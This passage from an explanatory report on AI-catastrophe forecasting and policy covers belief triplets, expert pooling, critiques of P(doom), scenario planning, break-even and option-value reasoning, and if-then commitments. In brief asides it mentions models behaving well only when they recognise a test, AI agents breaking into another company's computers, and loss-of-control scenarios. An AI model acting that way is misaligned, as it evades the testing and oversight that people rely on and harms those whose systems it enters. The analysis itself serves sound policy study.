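Lohn's solution is to have each expert divide a total of 1 among three quantities: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The Belief is C and the Plausibility is 1 − N. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N)

For the die, this gives 1/3. Very different triplets can produce the same probability:

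| Triplet [C, N, I] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant. A policymaker who trusts this expert can treat AI like any well-understood hazard and work out how much protection a 25% risk justifies. More research wouldn't help. The second expert has almost no evidence either way, so a small discovery could change the estimate greatly. If 0.01 of the ignorance became evidence against catastrophe, the probability would fall to 7%, and if it became evidence for catastrophe, the probability would rise to 79%. A policymaker who trusts this expert may do best to fund research first.

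Triplets can also change what a disagreement seems to be about. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration started at 0.1% and 25%. Lohn shows that both could have had the same Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics' triplet might have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have been arguing only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much anyone knows. Lohn doubts this was the case, because the concerned group did offer evidence in favour, such as the fate of less intelligent species. But nobody asked the participants, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from ignorance.

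The conversion formula is the weakest part of the proposal. An expert with slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it might give [0.01, 0, 0.99], which the formula converts to a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance evenly, as with the unseen sides of the die, gives about 50% instead. It also gives about 50% for the second triplet in the table, rather than 25%. Analysts should ask experts for the triplet itself, because they can't recover it from a probability.

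### Combining two experts who disagree

Lohn combines triplets with a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Suppose that expert A gives [0.15, 0.85, 0] and expert B gives [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Neither admits any ignorance. The first step is to multiply each of A's numbers by each of B's:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 | 0.12 |
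| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree in two of the cells, with 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.68 against. They contradict each other in the other two, which add up to a conflict of 0.29. Lohn works through two of the several ways to deal with this conflict.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71. The combined triplet is [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief, Plausibility and probability are all 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance. The triplet is then [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%.

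Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, even though neither expert went below 15%, because it treats their estimates as independent evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. If the experts have read the same papers, the rule counts the same evidence twice. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of average, for such cases, and it would give about 17% here. Experts on AI risk mostly draw on the same few studies and arguments, so 17% is the more sensible answer.

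The result also depends on what the experts meant by their original numbers. If A's remaining 85% and B's remaining 80% represent ignorance rather than certainty that all will be well, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%.

Dempster's rule fails when the conflict is severe. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it's concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The rule discards everything they disagree about and concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. Yager's rule would put 99.99% on ignorance, which is safer but of little use for diagnosis. Lohn acknowledges that these methods can produce paradoxes and that none of them is always best.

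Another limit is that we know a die has six sides, whereas an expert who puts their ignorance about AI at 70% has to judge how much there is to know, including things nobody has thought of. Lohn accepts that this is an attempt "to quantify the unknowable" and that people have had more practice with probabilities.

High Plausibility could also mislead governments. Lohn suggests that alarming figures may lead to bolder policies, but a disaster that nobody has studied would have a Plausibility close to 100%, however absurd it was. The most useful part of Lohn's proposal is probably the simplest, which is that policymakers should keep asking for a probability and then ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

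### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would go further and keep these probabilities out of public policy, as they argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They reissued the essay in October 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, whereas a gambler can follow a racing tip without knowing the reason for it. If a government banned companies from releasing open models, for instance, the people who lost money would want to know why. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction from AI.

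*Induction* uses past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. The reference class problem arises again with extinction from AI, because there are no comparable records.

*Deduction* uses a reliable model of how something works. In a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes gives a two-thirds chance of catching a thief on a particular night, because he has worked out that the thief is searching a known set of plaster busts for a jewel. In a real example, scientists understand the physics of asteroid impacts and have observed thousands of small ones, so they can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Some forecasters have tried to model AI by assuming that a system as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that were true, it would only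 help predict when such systems will arrive, not whether people could control them.

*Subjective judgement* requires the sceptic to trust the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave for their estimates and found mostly speculation that anyone might come up with. A good track record doesn't help much either, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

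Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does the same except that they never go below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score.

The number is as large as a trillion questions partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck with the questions hides the tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough, and only about 800 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. Even 800 is far more than the tournament's 172 questions.

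Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Some forecasting sites use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens. They think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the top of their range. But an estimate near the top often reflects what the forecaster believes. If you think the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, your probability should be the average, about 0.5%.

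The first reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid judging the probability of disaster, because every decision implies something about it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the probability, p, of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. On average the rule prevents p × $5 trillion of damage, so it pays for itself if p is above 0.2%. A government that weighs only these costs and rejects the rule is acting as if p were below 0.2%, even if no one has written down an estimate.

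Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly object that this calculation shows what a government would have to believe without giving it good reason to believe it. The calculation still makes the question easier, because someone who puts the risk at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 3% should both support the rule and don't need to settle their disagreement first.

The second reply is that rough numbers expose disagreements that words hide. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that wording, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If two ministers both call AI catastrophe "unlikely", one may mean a 20% chance and the other a one-in-a-million chance, and they will want very different policies.

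Narayanan and Kapoor are right that "the risk is 3%" is a poor justification for an expensive law, because nobody can explain to the people who pay for it why the figure isn't 0.3%. But they don't show that officials would make better decisions without seeing the estimates, and they don't object to forecasting for research or by private companies. Officials can use estimates to find out where they disagree and which policies depend on the size of the risk, as long as the public case for a policy rests on more than the number.

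### What the forecasts are for

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book about prediction, is also sceptical. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by our wishes. She thinks estimates of the risk from AI are "all over the place because we are clueless".

Véliz's examples don't fully support this. Nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave 2.1% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The first question covers an extra century, so some of the difference may not come from cluelessness. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so she must believe that some guesses about AI are better than others.

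Her stronger point is that forecasts can frighten people into paralysis, or into handing power to anyone who promises to keep them safe. She thinks both make the world more dangerous. She adds that the executives making the decisions are mostly gambling with other people's lives.

Forecasts can also change events by attracting money. Gordon Moore's observation about how fast computer chips were improving became a target that the industry planned around, which helped keep it true. Predictions that powerful AI is close could bring it closer in the same way. Predictions of disaster might too, if investors conclude that anything so dangerous must also be valuable.

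Harford asks what the forecasts are meant to achieve, since people make predictions for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation. The early economic forecaster Roger Babson, for example, advertised his successes heavily even though his method didn't work very well. Harford wonders whether swapping P(doom) estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about regulating AI or to avoid one.

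Even an accurate forecast can fail to help. Harford retells a story from the business strategy expert Kees van der Heijden about a large manufacturer of mainframe computers. Its planners had carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want but hadn't thought about what kind of machine would provide it, and much of the demand went to laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk of an AI catastrophe was exactly 5% still wouldn't know whether to guard power stations, biology laboratories or AI companies' data centres.

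### Planning for several futures

Scenario planning starts with questions like the one the mainframe company missed. Planners write several different accounts of the future and ask how well a plan would work in each. They need to agree that each account is possible and would matter, but not on which is most likely.

In its 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the American research organisation RAND advises officials to use forecasts as material for scenarios. It does so because it has little confidence in any specific date for AGI, though it considers trends in computing power and investment fairly solid. No forecast of AGI's arrival has ever been scored, since AGI hasn't arrived. Defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

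In its review, RAND separates measures that are useful in every scenario from those that suit only some. Whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, a government will want people who can test AI systems. But strict near-term safety rules make sense mainly if it is coming soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. RAND wants officials to state these assumptions openly so that they know which policies to reconsider when new evidence arrives. It also admits that some preparations would come too late if AGI arrives within a few years, as leaders of some AI companies expect.

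Language models wrote most of RAND's review, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it. The researchers found some invented references, which is a reason to check the review's sources before relying on its details. The advice may still be sound, and much of it is ordinary practice in defence planning.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It listed 25 factors that could affect important decisions, then reduced them to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether a method exists that reliably gives AI systems their developers' goals. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers.

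They then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an all-out US-China AI race in which AI can't speed up AI research, because they thought governments would then see less reason to race. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. They grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised these with help from 20 outside experts.

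CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. In "Plateau", progress slows because developers run short of good data and money. In one ending, "A bright winter", AI remains a useful and cheap tool. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model, and hackers use the uncensored versions that spread online to attack businesses and local governments. The major powers then ban the release of such models. In "Big AI", a few companies come to dominate, and in the ending "Silicon blackmail" even governments can't challenge them.

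CFG wants policymakers to test their plans against these futures. Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether its hospitals should run open models on their own computers or rent AI from one large company:

| Future | Open models | One large supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A bright winter | Cheap and good enough | Works, but probably costs more |
| Decentralised mayhem | Hospitals lose access to new models while attacks increase | Better defences, at a high price |
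| Silicon blackmail | Hospitals keep their independence, but may fall behind | The supplier can dictate terms |

Each plan does badly in at least one future. The ministry might therefore choose software that can switch between models, and also spend more on computer security, which would help in all three futures. It can decide this without estimating how likely any of them is.

### What scenarios cannot provide

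The ministry can't work out how much to spend from scenarios alone. Paying an extra $50 million a year to be able to switch suppliers may be sensible if "Silicon blackmail" has a 20% chance of happening, but wasteful if the chance is 0.1%. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each future seriously. But a ministry that also has to prepare for pandemics and floods can't afford to prepare fully for everything.

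Planners also make unstated judgments of probability when they choose scenarios. CFG had to decide which of the 512 combinations were too implausible to keep. It dropped others for different reasons, including futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. CFG explains that it left these out "not because it is unlikely" but because stories about misuse are more useful to policymakers. That is reasonable for testing plans, but it means that the share of scenarios that end badly can't be used as a forecast.

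A well-told story can also seem more likely than it is, as Tversky and Kahneman found when they asked forecasters about Poland. Leaving out probabilities doesn't prevent this, because readers still form an impression of how likely each story is and have no stated figure to check it against.

Events may also make a scenario less useful without proving it wrong. In the "Plateau" scenario, progress has levelled off and investors have lost interest by late 2026. In the real 2026, AI's mathematics scores and the leading companies' revenue have grown faster than LEAP's forecasters expected. Progress could still stall next year, so planners shouldn't discard the scenario, but they should probably spend less time on it than they would have in April 2025. To decide how much less, they have to judge how likely the scenario is.

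## How to decide before the question is settled

A government can often decide what to do about AI with only a rough idea of how likely a disaster is. Some measures are worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 5%. For others, the size of the risk matters less than whether a warning would come in time.

### Expected value and the break-even cost

The expected value of a measure is its average benefit, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity (about 820 million people) by 2050 at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. At the lower risk, a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth averts:

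0.1 × 1% × 820 million = 0.82 million expected deaths

At the higher risk it averts 4.1 million.

To compare this with the cost of the measure, we need a value for a life. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies use about $10 million when they write safety policies. Most countries couldn't afford that, so suppose we use $1 million for a worldwide disaster. The measure is then worth $0.82 trillion at a 1% risk and $4.1 trillion at 5%:

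| Cost of the measure | Worth it at a 1% risk? | Worth it at a 5% risk? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $2 trillion | No | Yes |
| $10 trillion | No | No |

Two people who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 5% will disagree about the measure only if it costs between $0.82 trillion and $4.1 trillion. In general, a measure pays for itself if the risk is above:

p = C / (r × L)

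Here C is the cost, r is the share of the risk that the measure removes, and L is the loss if disaster happens. For the $100 billion measure, L is $820 trillion and the break-even risk is about 0.12%.

The weak point is r, which is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself. If the $100 billion measure removes only a hundredth of the risk, it breaks even at a risk of 1.2%, so whether it is worth its cost again depends on whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

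Jones starts from how people treat ordinary dangers. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones thinks this shows that people will pay a lot to avoid a risk of this size, but doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

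Jones then uses his model to calculate what share of GDP a country should spend each year on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. In the main case, the risk is 1% over the next decade, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount is 15.8% of GDP, even with no value placed on future generations. If the risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

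Jones's model is more sensitive to the forecast than these results suggest. With his other numbers unchanged, the best amount to spend falls to zero when the risk drops to about 0.24% per decade. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%. If the risk is constant, those forecasts are about 0.05% and 0.4% per decade. Under the model, a country should spend nothing if it believes the superforecasters and about 5% of GDP if it believes the experts.

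The case for spending nothing depends on how much risk the first dollars would remove. In Jones's main case, spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade removes only about 3% of the total risk. If a few cheap measures would remove more risk per dollar, even the superforecasters should support them.

### Waiting for a warning

A government doesn't have to choose between acting now and never acting. Suppose that acting now costs 2 and prevents a loss of 100, and that the threat is real with a probability of 5%. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 5, so acting now is better. But the government could also wait for a warning. Acting then still costs 2, but it works only if the warning comes in time. If q is the chance of that, and no warning comes when the threat isn't real, the expected cost of waiting is:

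0.05 × [2q + 100(1 − q)] = 5 − 4.9q

This is below 2 only if q is more than about 61%.

People who put the risk higher should want a more reliable warning before they agree to wait. At a 10% risk, waiting makes sense only if q exceeds 82%, and at 20%, only if it exceeds 92%. If the risk is below 2%, acting now isn't worthwhile whatever q is. Two people who put the risk at 5% and 10% can therefore agree to wait if they both think q is 90%, and agree to act if they both think it is 50%.

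Nobody has measured q for AI. It could be high if smaller disasters come first, as some LEAP panellists expect. But if models behave well whenever they recognise a test, q is lower than one would expect from the amount of testing.

A government can also pay to raise q. When q is 50%, waiting costs 2.55 on average, so acting now is better. If independent tests of new models cost 0.5 and raise q to 80%, waiting costs 1.58, including the tests, which makes it the best choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies should adopt AI, compares waiting with running a small pilot. Both let the company decide later, but only the pilot teaches it how to use the technology.

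According to the same paper, a delay preserves an option only if the company can act later and its possible losses are limited. A government doesn't meet the first condition if it has no legal power to stop a dangerous system, and it doesn't meet the second if the system could cause extinction.

Warnings can also be false. Let f be the chance of a warning when the threat isn't real, and suppose the government acts on every warning. This adds 0.95 × 2f to the expected cost of waiting. If f is 30%, q has to exceed about 73% instead of 61%. If f is 100%, waiting can never be better than acting now, because it always costs at least 2.

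Even a warning that is usually false can be worth acting on. If q is 80% and f is 30%, the threat is real in only about 12% of the cases where a warning arrives in time. But ignoring the warning has an expected loss of about 12, compared with 2 for acting on it. The government should expect about seven false alarms for every correct warning, and it may find that hard to explain to voters.

### Harm that cannot be undone

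Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop wild land. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry showed that delaying an irreversible decision has extra value if more information is coming. Economists call this extra value option value, or quasi-option value.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. The owner of some land can develop it now, or wait and decide in the second period, but can't undo development. Suppose that in the second period developed land will be worth 12, and wild land will be worth either 0 or 20 with equal probability. An owner who has to decide today will compare 12 with the average of 10 and develop the land. An owner who waits to learn the value of the wild land will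 get 12 in one case and 20 in the other, or 16 on average. The option value is the difference:

E[max(12, X)] − max(12, E[X]) = 16 − 12 = 4

X is the value of the wild land and E means the average. The owner should develop now only if using the land in the first period is worth more than 4. Fisher shows that option value is never negative, even if the owner doesn't dislike risk. Option value depends on the owner both learning something and being free to act on it.

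Both sides of the debate about AI can use this argument. A company that publishes an open-weight model can't recall the copies, so holding the model back preserves the choice to publish it later. But the money companies spend complying with a law can't be recovered either, and the OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the loss of benefits. The important question is which mistake would be harder to correct. Releasing a dangerous model is harder to correct than passing a bad law, because nobody can withdraw the model from everyone who has downloaded it, while parliaments can repeal the law, though often slowly.

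People who want to "wait and see" about AI often mean that companies should keep building while governments watch. In Fisher's example, though, waiting means leaving the land undeveloped. The argument therefore supports delaying an irreversible release more strongly than it supports delaying a rule that can be repealed.

The value of learning can also be smaller than the cost of delay. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) asks whether to cut emissions now or first learn how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Waiting lets planners choose a better level of cuts, but it also makes the cuts more expensive. The two effects balance when the proportional increase in cost is:

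(variance that learning removes) / (average response)²

If the average response is 3°C of warming and waiting would remove all of a variance of 1, waiting is a mistake if it makes cuts more than 1/9, or about 11%, more expensive. The textbook reports that studies using realistic climate figures usually favour acting early, but nobody has comparable figures for AI.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not development went ahead. That assumption is only partly true of AI. Researchers can study existing systems during a pause, but they can't test a system that nobody has built. A complete halt would therefore have less option value than Arrow and Fisher's model implies. That is a reason to build some advanced systems under close supervision, but not to release them.

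### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act on limited evidence, their measures might be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society could be unprepared, and a sudden leap in AI's abilities might make it too late to reduce the risk.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can now improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers questions, so the amount used in training may no longer show how capable the model is. A government that wrote this threshold into law has to notice the problem and amend the law.

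Bengio and colleagues also note that leading systems improve greatly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. This difference in speed affects the chance that a warning comes in time. If a country needs three years to pass and enforce a law, a warning two years before a disaster comes too late. Giving a regulator emergency powers in advance could therefore improve q as much as better testing would.

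Governments can also influence how soon the evidence arrives. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments should help researchers look for risks instead of waiting for proof. It quotes an account of how scientists predicted ozone damage and global warming before anyone had detected them, which led people to check. If governments had refused to fund measurements until someone proved there was harm, the proof would have taken longer.

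Ozone is a favourable example of early action because the prediction was right. The fear that recombinant DNA would cause an epidemic was wrong, but officials relaxed the safety rules within a few years, partly because the rules were easy to change. Laws with an expiry date would give AI policy some of the same protection against entrenching a mistake.

The 2025 report suggests that early-warning systems could reduce the dilemma. Some, such as if-then commitments, require developers to take specific precautions when new evidence of danger appears. Others require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. If there is no evidence either way, the first approach allows the release and the second prevents it, so someone has to decide in advance who should bear the consequences of not knowing.

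The right time to act also depends on the type of harm. RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommends basing security measures on what AI systems have been shown to do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern before anyone sells access to it. Help for workers can wait until job losses appear in the data, but governments need to prepare it in advance because retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance can take years to set up.

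### Precaution, regret and robustness

When people can't agree on a probability, they can use decision rules that don't need a single agreed figure. Three well-known ones are the precautionary principle, minimax regret and robust decision making, which can lead to different choices.

Suppose the only protection against a threat is to slow down the whole AI industry. This prevents the disaster but loses benefits worth 30, whether or not the threat is real. A disaster does damage worth 100. Monitoring costs 2, and if the threat is real, it gives a timely warning 80% of the time, after which the government slows the industry down. If the threat is real, the average total loss with monitoring is therefore 2 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 46.

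| Policy | Cost if the threat is real | Cost if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Monitor | 46 | 2 |
| Slow down | 30 | 30 |

The precautionary principle, which governments endorsed at the UN's Rio summit in 1992, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that the principle could apply even to threats whose existence scientists dispute, among which it includes extinction from AI. Its example is a California bill, SB 1047, meant to cover models more advanced than any then known to exist. Opponents said the bill would discourage innovation, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

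In this mild form, the principle rules out one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't settle whether to monitor or slow down. A stronger form is to pick the policy with the least bad worst case. The worst cases in the table are 100, 46 and 30, so this rule leads to slowing down. Because the rule ignores probability, the result would be the same if the threat had a one-in-a-million chance of being real.

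Minimax regret also treats unnecessary precaution as a mistake. Regret is the difference between what a policy costs and what the best policy would have cost in the same situation. If the threat is real, the best policy is to slow down, at a cost of 30. If it isn't, the best is to do nothing. The rule chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret:

| Policy | Regret if the threat is real | Regret if it is not | Maximum |
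|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Monitor | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Slow down | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Minimax regret favors monitoring, but this depends on how we wrote the table. The 46 for monitoring is an average of 32 when the warning is timely and 102 when it is late. If we give those cases separate columns, the maximum regret for monitoring rises to 72 and minimax regret favors slowing down, although no fact about AI has changed. It would also favor slowing down in the original table if slowing down cost less than about 18.

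Robust decision making tests each policy against many combinations of assumptions and looks for one that does reasonably well in most of them. For this example, we can try threat probabilities of 1%, 5% and 20%, and chances of a timely warning of 20%, 50% and 80%. In all nine combinations, the expected loss from monitoring is at most 1.9 higher than the best policy's. The difference is up to 9.2 for doing nothing and at least 10.8 for slowing down.

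Analysts would then look for the conditions in which monitoring fails. If monitoring has only a 20% chance of giving a timely warning, slowing down becomes the better choice once the threat's probability exceeds about 33%. An 80% chance raises that threshold to about 64%. The government could respond by improving its monitoring, or by deciding in advance which evidence would persuade it that the risk had passed the threshold.

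The rules differ mainly on whether to slow down. Strong precaution always recommends it here, minimax regret recommends it in one version of the table, and robust decision making recommends it only if high probabilities are plausible. None of them recommends doing nothing. Expected value would if everyone agreed on a 1% risk, since the average loss would then be 1 from doing nothing and 2.4 from monitoring. Robust decision making does slightly worse in that case in order to do much better if the risk turns out to be 20%.

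### A trial with government capabilities

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies robust decision making to the capabilities governments would need in an AI crisis. They argue that preparing for the most likely disaster can leave a country unprepared for a different one. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the UK hadn't planned for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, such as the one that causes Covid-19.

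They chose four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they used three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, to produce eight scenarios. They then rated particular government abilities on whether they would help, whether a government could use them in time, and what side effects they might have. Finally, they compared how the abilities ranked under several decision rules.

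Most decision rules ranked the abilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities decisive enough to stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. If the overall result holds up, a government could start preparing before its ministers agree on how cautious to be.

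So far this is only a demonstration. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 abilities they had listed. They did the ratings themselves, with at most two per ability, and they consider the specific ranking tentative. Their most worrying preliminary result is that some loss of control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities, so the whole response could fail if even one of those 12 were missing.

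### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Howard objects that reasoning about extinction can lead to absurd conclusions. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, even the slightest chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. Every invention carries some tiny risk of a catastrophe nobody has imagined, so we would have to stop inventing things. This reasoning about extinction resembles Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

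Very large finite numbers cause similar trouble. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 expected deaths. If the calculation also includes 10 million billion people who might otherwise live in the future, the expected deaths rise to 10 million, which could justify enormous spending.

Howard is right about infinite losses, which can't guide a choice anyway because refusing to build AI would also carry some chance of one. AI might prevent an extinction, for instance by helping to stop an engineered virus. But the case for reducing the risk from AI doesn't need infinities. Jones counts only people alive today and uses the value of life that US agencies already use for ordinary safety policies.

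If the possible loss is finite, a tiny probability of it justifies only modest spending. Using the earlier figures, someone who puts the risk at one in a million should pay at most $82 million for a measure that removes a tenth of it. The LEAP experts' probabilities of 1% and 5% aren't tiny, and many people insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions. If someone made up a 1% chance of an invasion, the break-even formula would justify a large budget for that too. A government therefore needs some reason to take the 1% seriously before using it in the formula. For AI there is at least some evidence, since companies are trying to build highly capable systems and agents have already broken into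 another company's computers. That makes the threat worth investigating, although it doesn't show that 1% is the right figure.

RAND's review also warns that a possible catastrophe can be used to defend almost any amount of spending on precautions. One safeguard is to ask advocates of a measure how much of the risk it would remove and how they know, since an ineffective measure isn't worthwhile however large the possible loss. Some measures could increase the risk, for example by slowing careful companies and letting careless ones take the lead.

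### The costs of caution

Precaution can also lead to deaths. Suppose that AI would speed up medical research enough to save a million lives a year, and that delaying it by a year would reduce by a tenth the risk of a catastrophe that kills 820 million people. The delay would lead to a million deaths. It would prevent an expected 0.82 million deaths if the original risk is 1%, and 4.1 million if it is 5%. In this example, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on which estimate of the risk is right.

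In earlier work, Jones found that it can be worth accepting relatively large risks to develop AI if it reduces mortality as well as increasing economic growth. People who would otherwise die of cancer have less to lose from taking those risks, and more to gain, than people who are already safe.

Rules also have drawbacks that are harder to see. RAND's review notes that large companies can bear the expense of complying with rules more easily than start-ups can, and that restrictions on open models could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Poorly designed rules could also limit the tools that people use to defend themselves against attacks. Nobody can count the discoveries that researchers would have made without the rules, so these drawbacks receive less attention than a vivid disaster.

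The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong precautionary principle contradicts itself, because regulation can also do serious harm, and a principle that forbids anything potentially dangerous therefore forbids regulation too. The mild version avoids this objection because it requires only cost-effective measures. Its supporters still have to count the lives lost through delay, and its opponents have to count the expected deaths from catastrophe.

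### Competition with other problems

Howard also complains that worrying about an AI apocalypse distracts people from autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that focusing on extinction and superintelligence is counterproductive for AI safety more broadly. Howard doesn't measure how much attention is diverted. Interest in one danger of AI might increase interest in the others, or reduce it.

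The trade-off is clearer with money. Charity evaluators have estimated that insecticide-treated nets can save a life for roughly $5,000 where malaria is worst. At that price, $1 billion would save about 200,000 lives. To save as many lives in expectation, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to remove about 2.4% of the risk of catastrophe if the risk is 1%, or 0.5% of it if the risk is 5%. A measure that is worth its cost can therefore still be a poor use of a limited budget.

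The same test applies to pandemics and nuclear war. LEAP's experts expect causes other than AI to remain important however fast AI improves. The best place to spend the next billion dollars is where it would remove the most risk, which isn't necessarily where the risk is largest. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much risk it would remove if spent on AI.

Some measures avoid much of this competition because they also help with other problems. Better security for hospital computers protects patients from ordinary criminals as well as AI agents. Better monitoring of disease outbreaks helps against natural pandemics as well as engineered ones.

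Such side benefits can greatly lower the level of risk needed to justify a measure. A measure that costs 2 and prevents a loss of 100 breaks even at a 2% risk. If it also brings ordinary benefits worth 1.5, it breaks even at 0.5%. These benefits also make the measure easier to justify to people who reject every published probability of extinction.

But measures that help whether or not the threat becomes real may not be enough in the worst case. In their trial, Mengesha and colleagues found that the abilities needed only for the most extreme scenarios were those for containing AI systems, including shutting off access to models, computing power and infrastructure. Governments would have little other use for some of these powers and could abuse them, so the case for acquiring them depends much more on how likely the worst scenarios are.

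## Commitments and triggers in practice

People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still agree on what to do if a particular warning sign appears. AI companies have made promises of this kind since 2023, and events in 2026 seriously tested those promises for the first time.

### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment has four parts: a capability or event to watch for, a test that detects it, a measure that follows, and someone who enforces the measure. A company might promise, for example, that if outside chemists find its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it will keep the model off the market until a regulator approves the safeguards.

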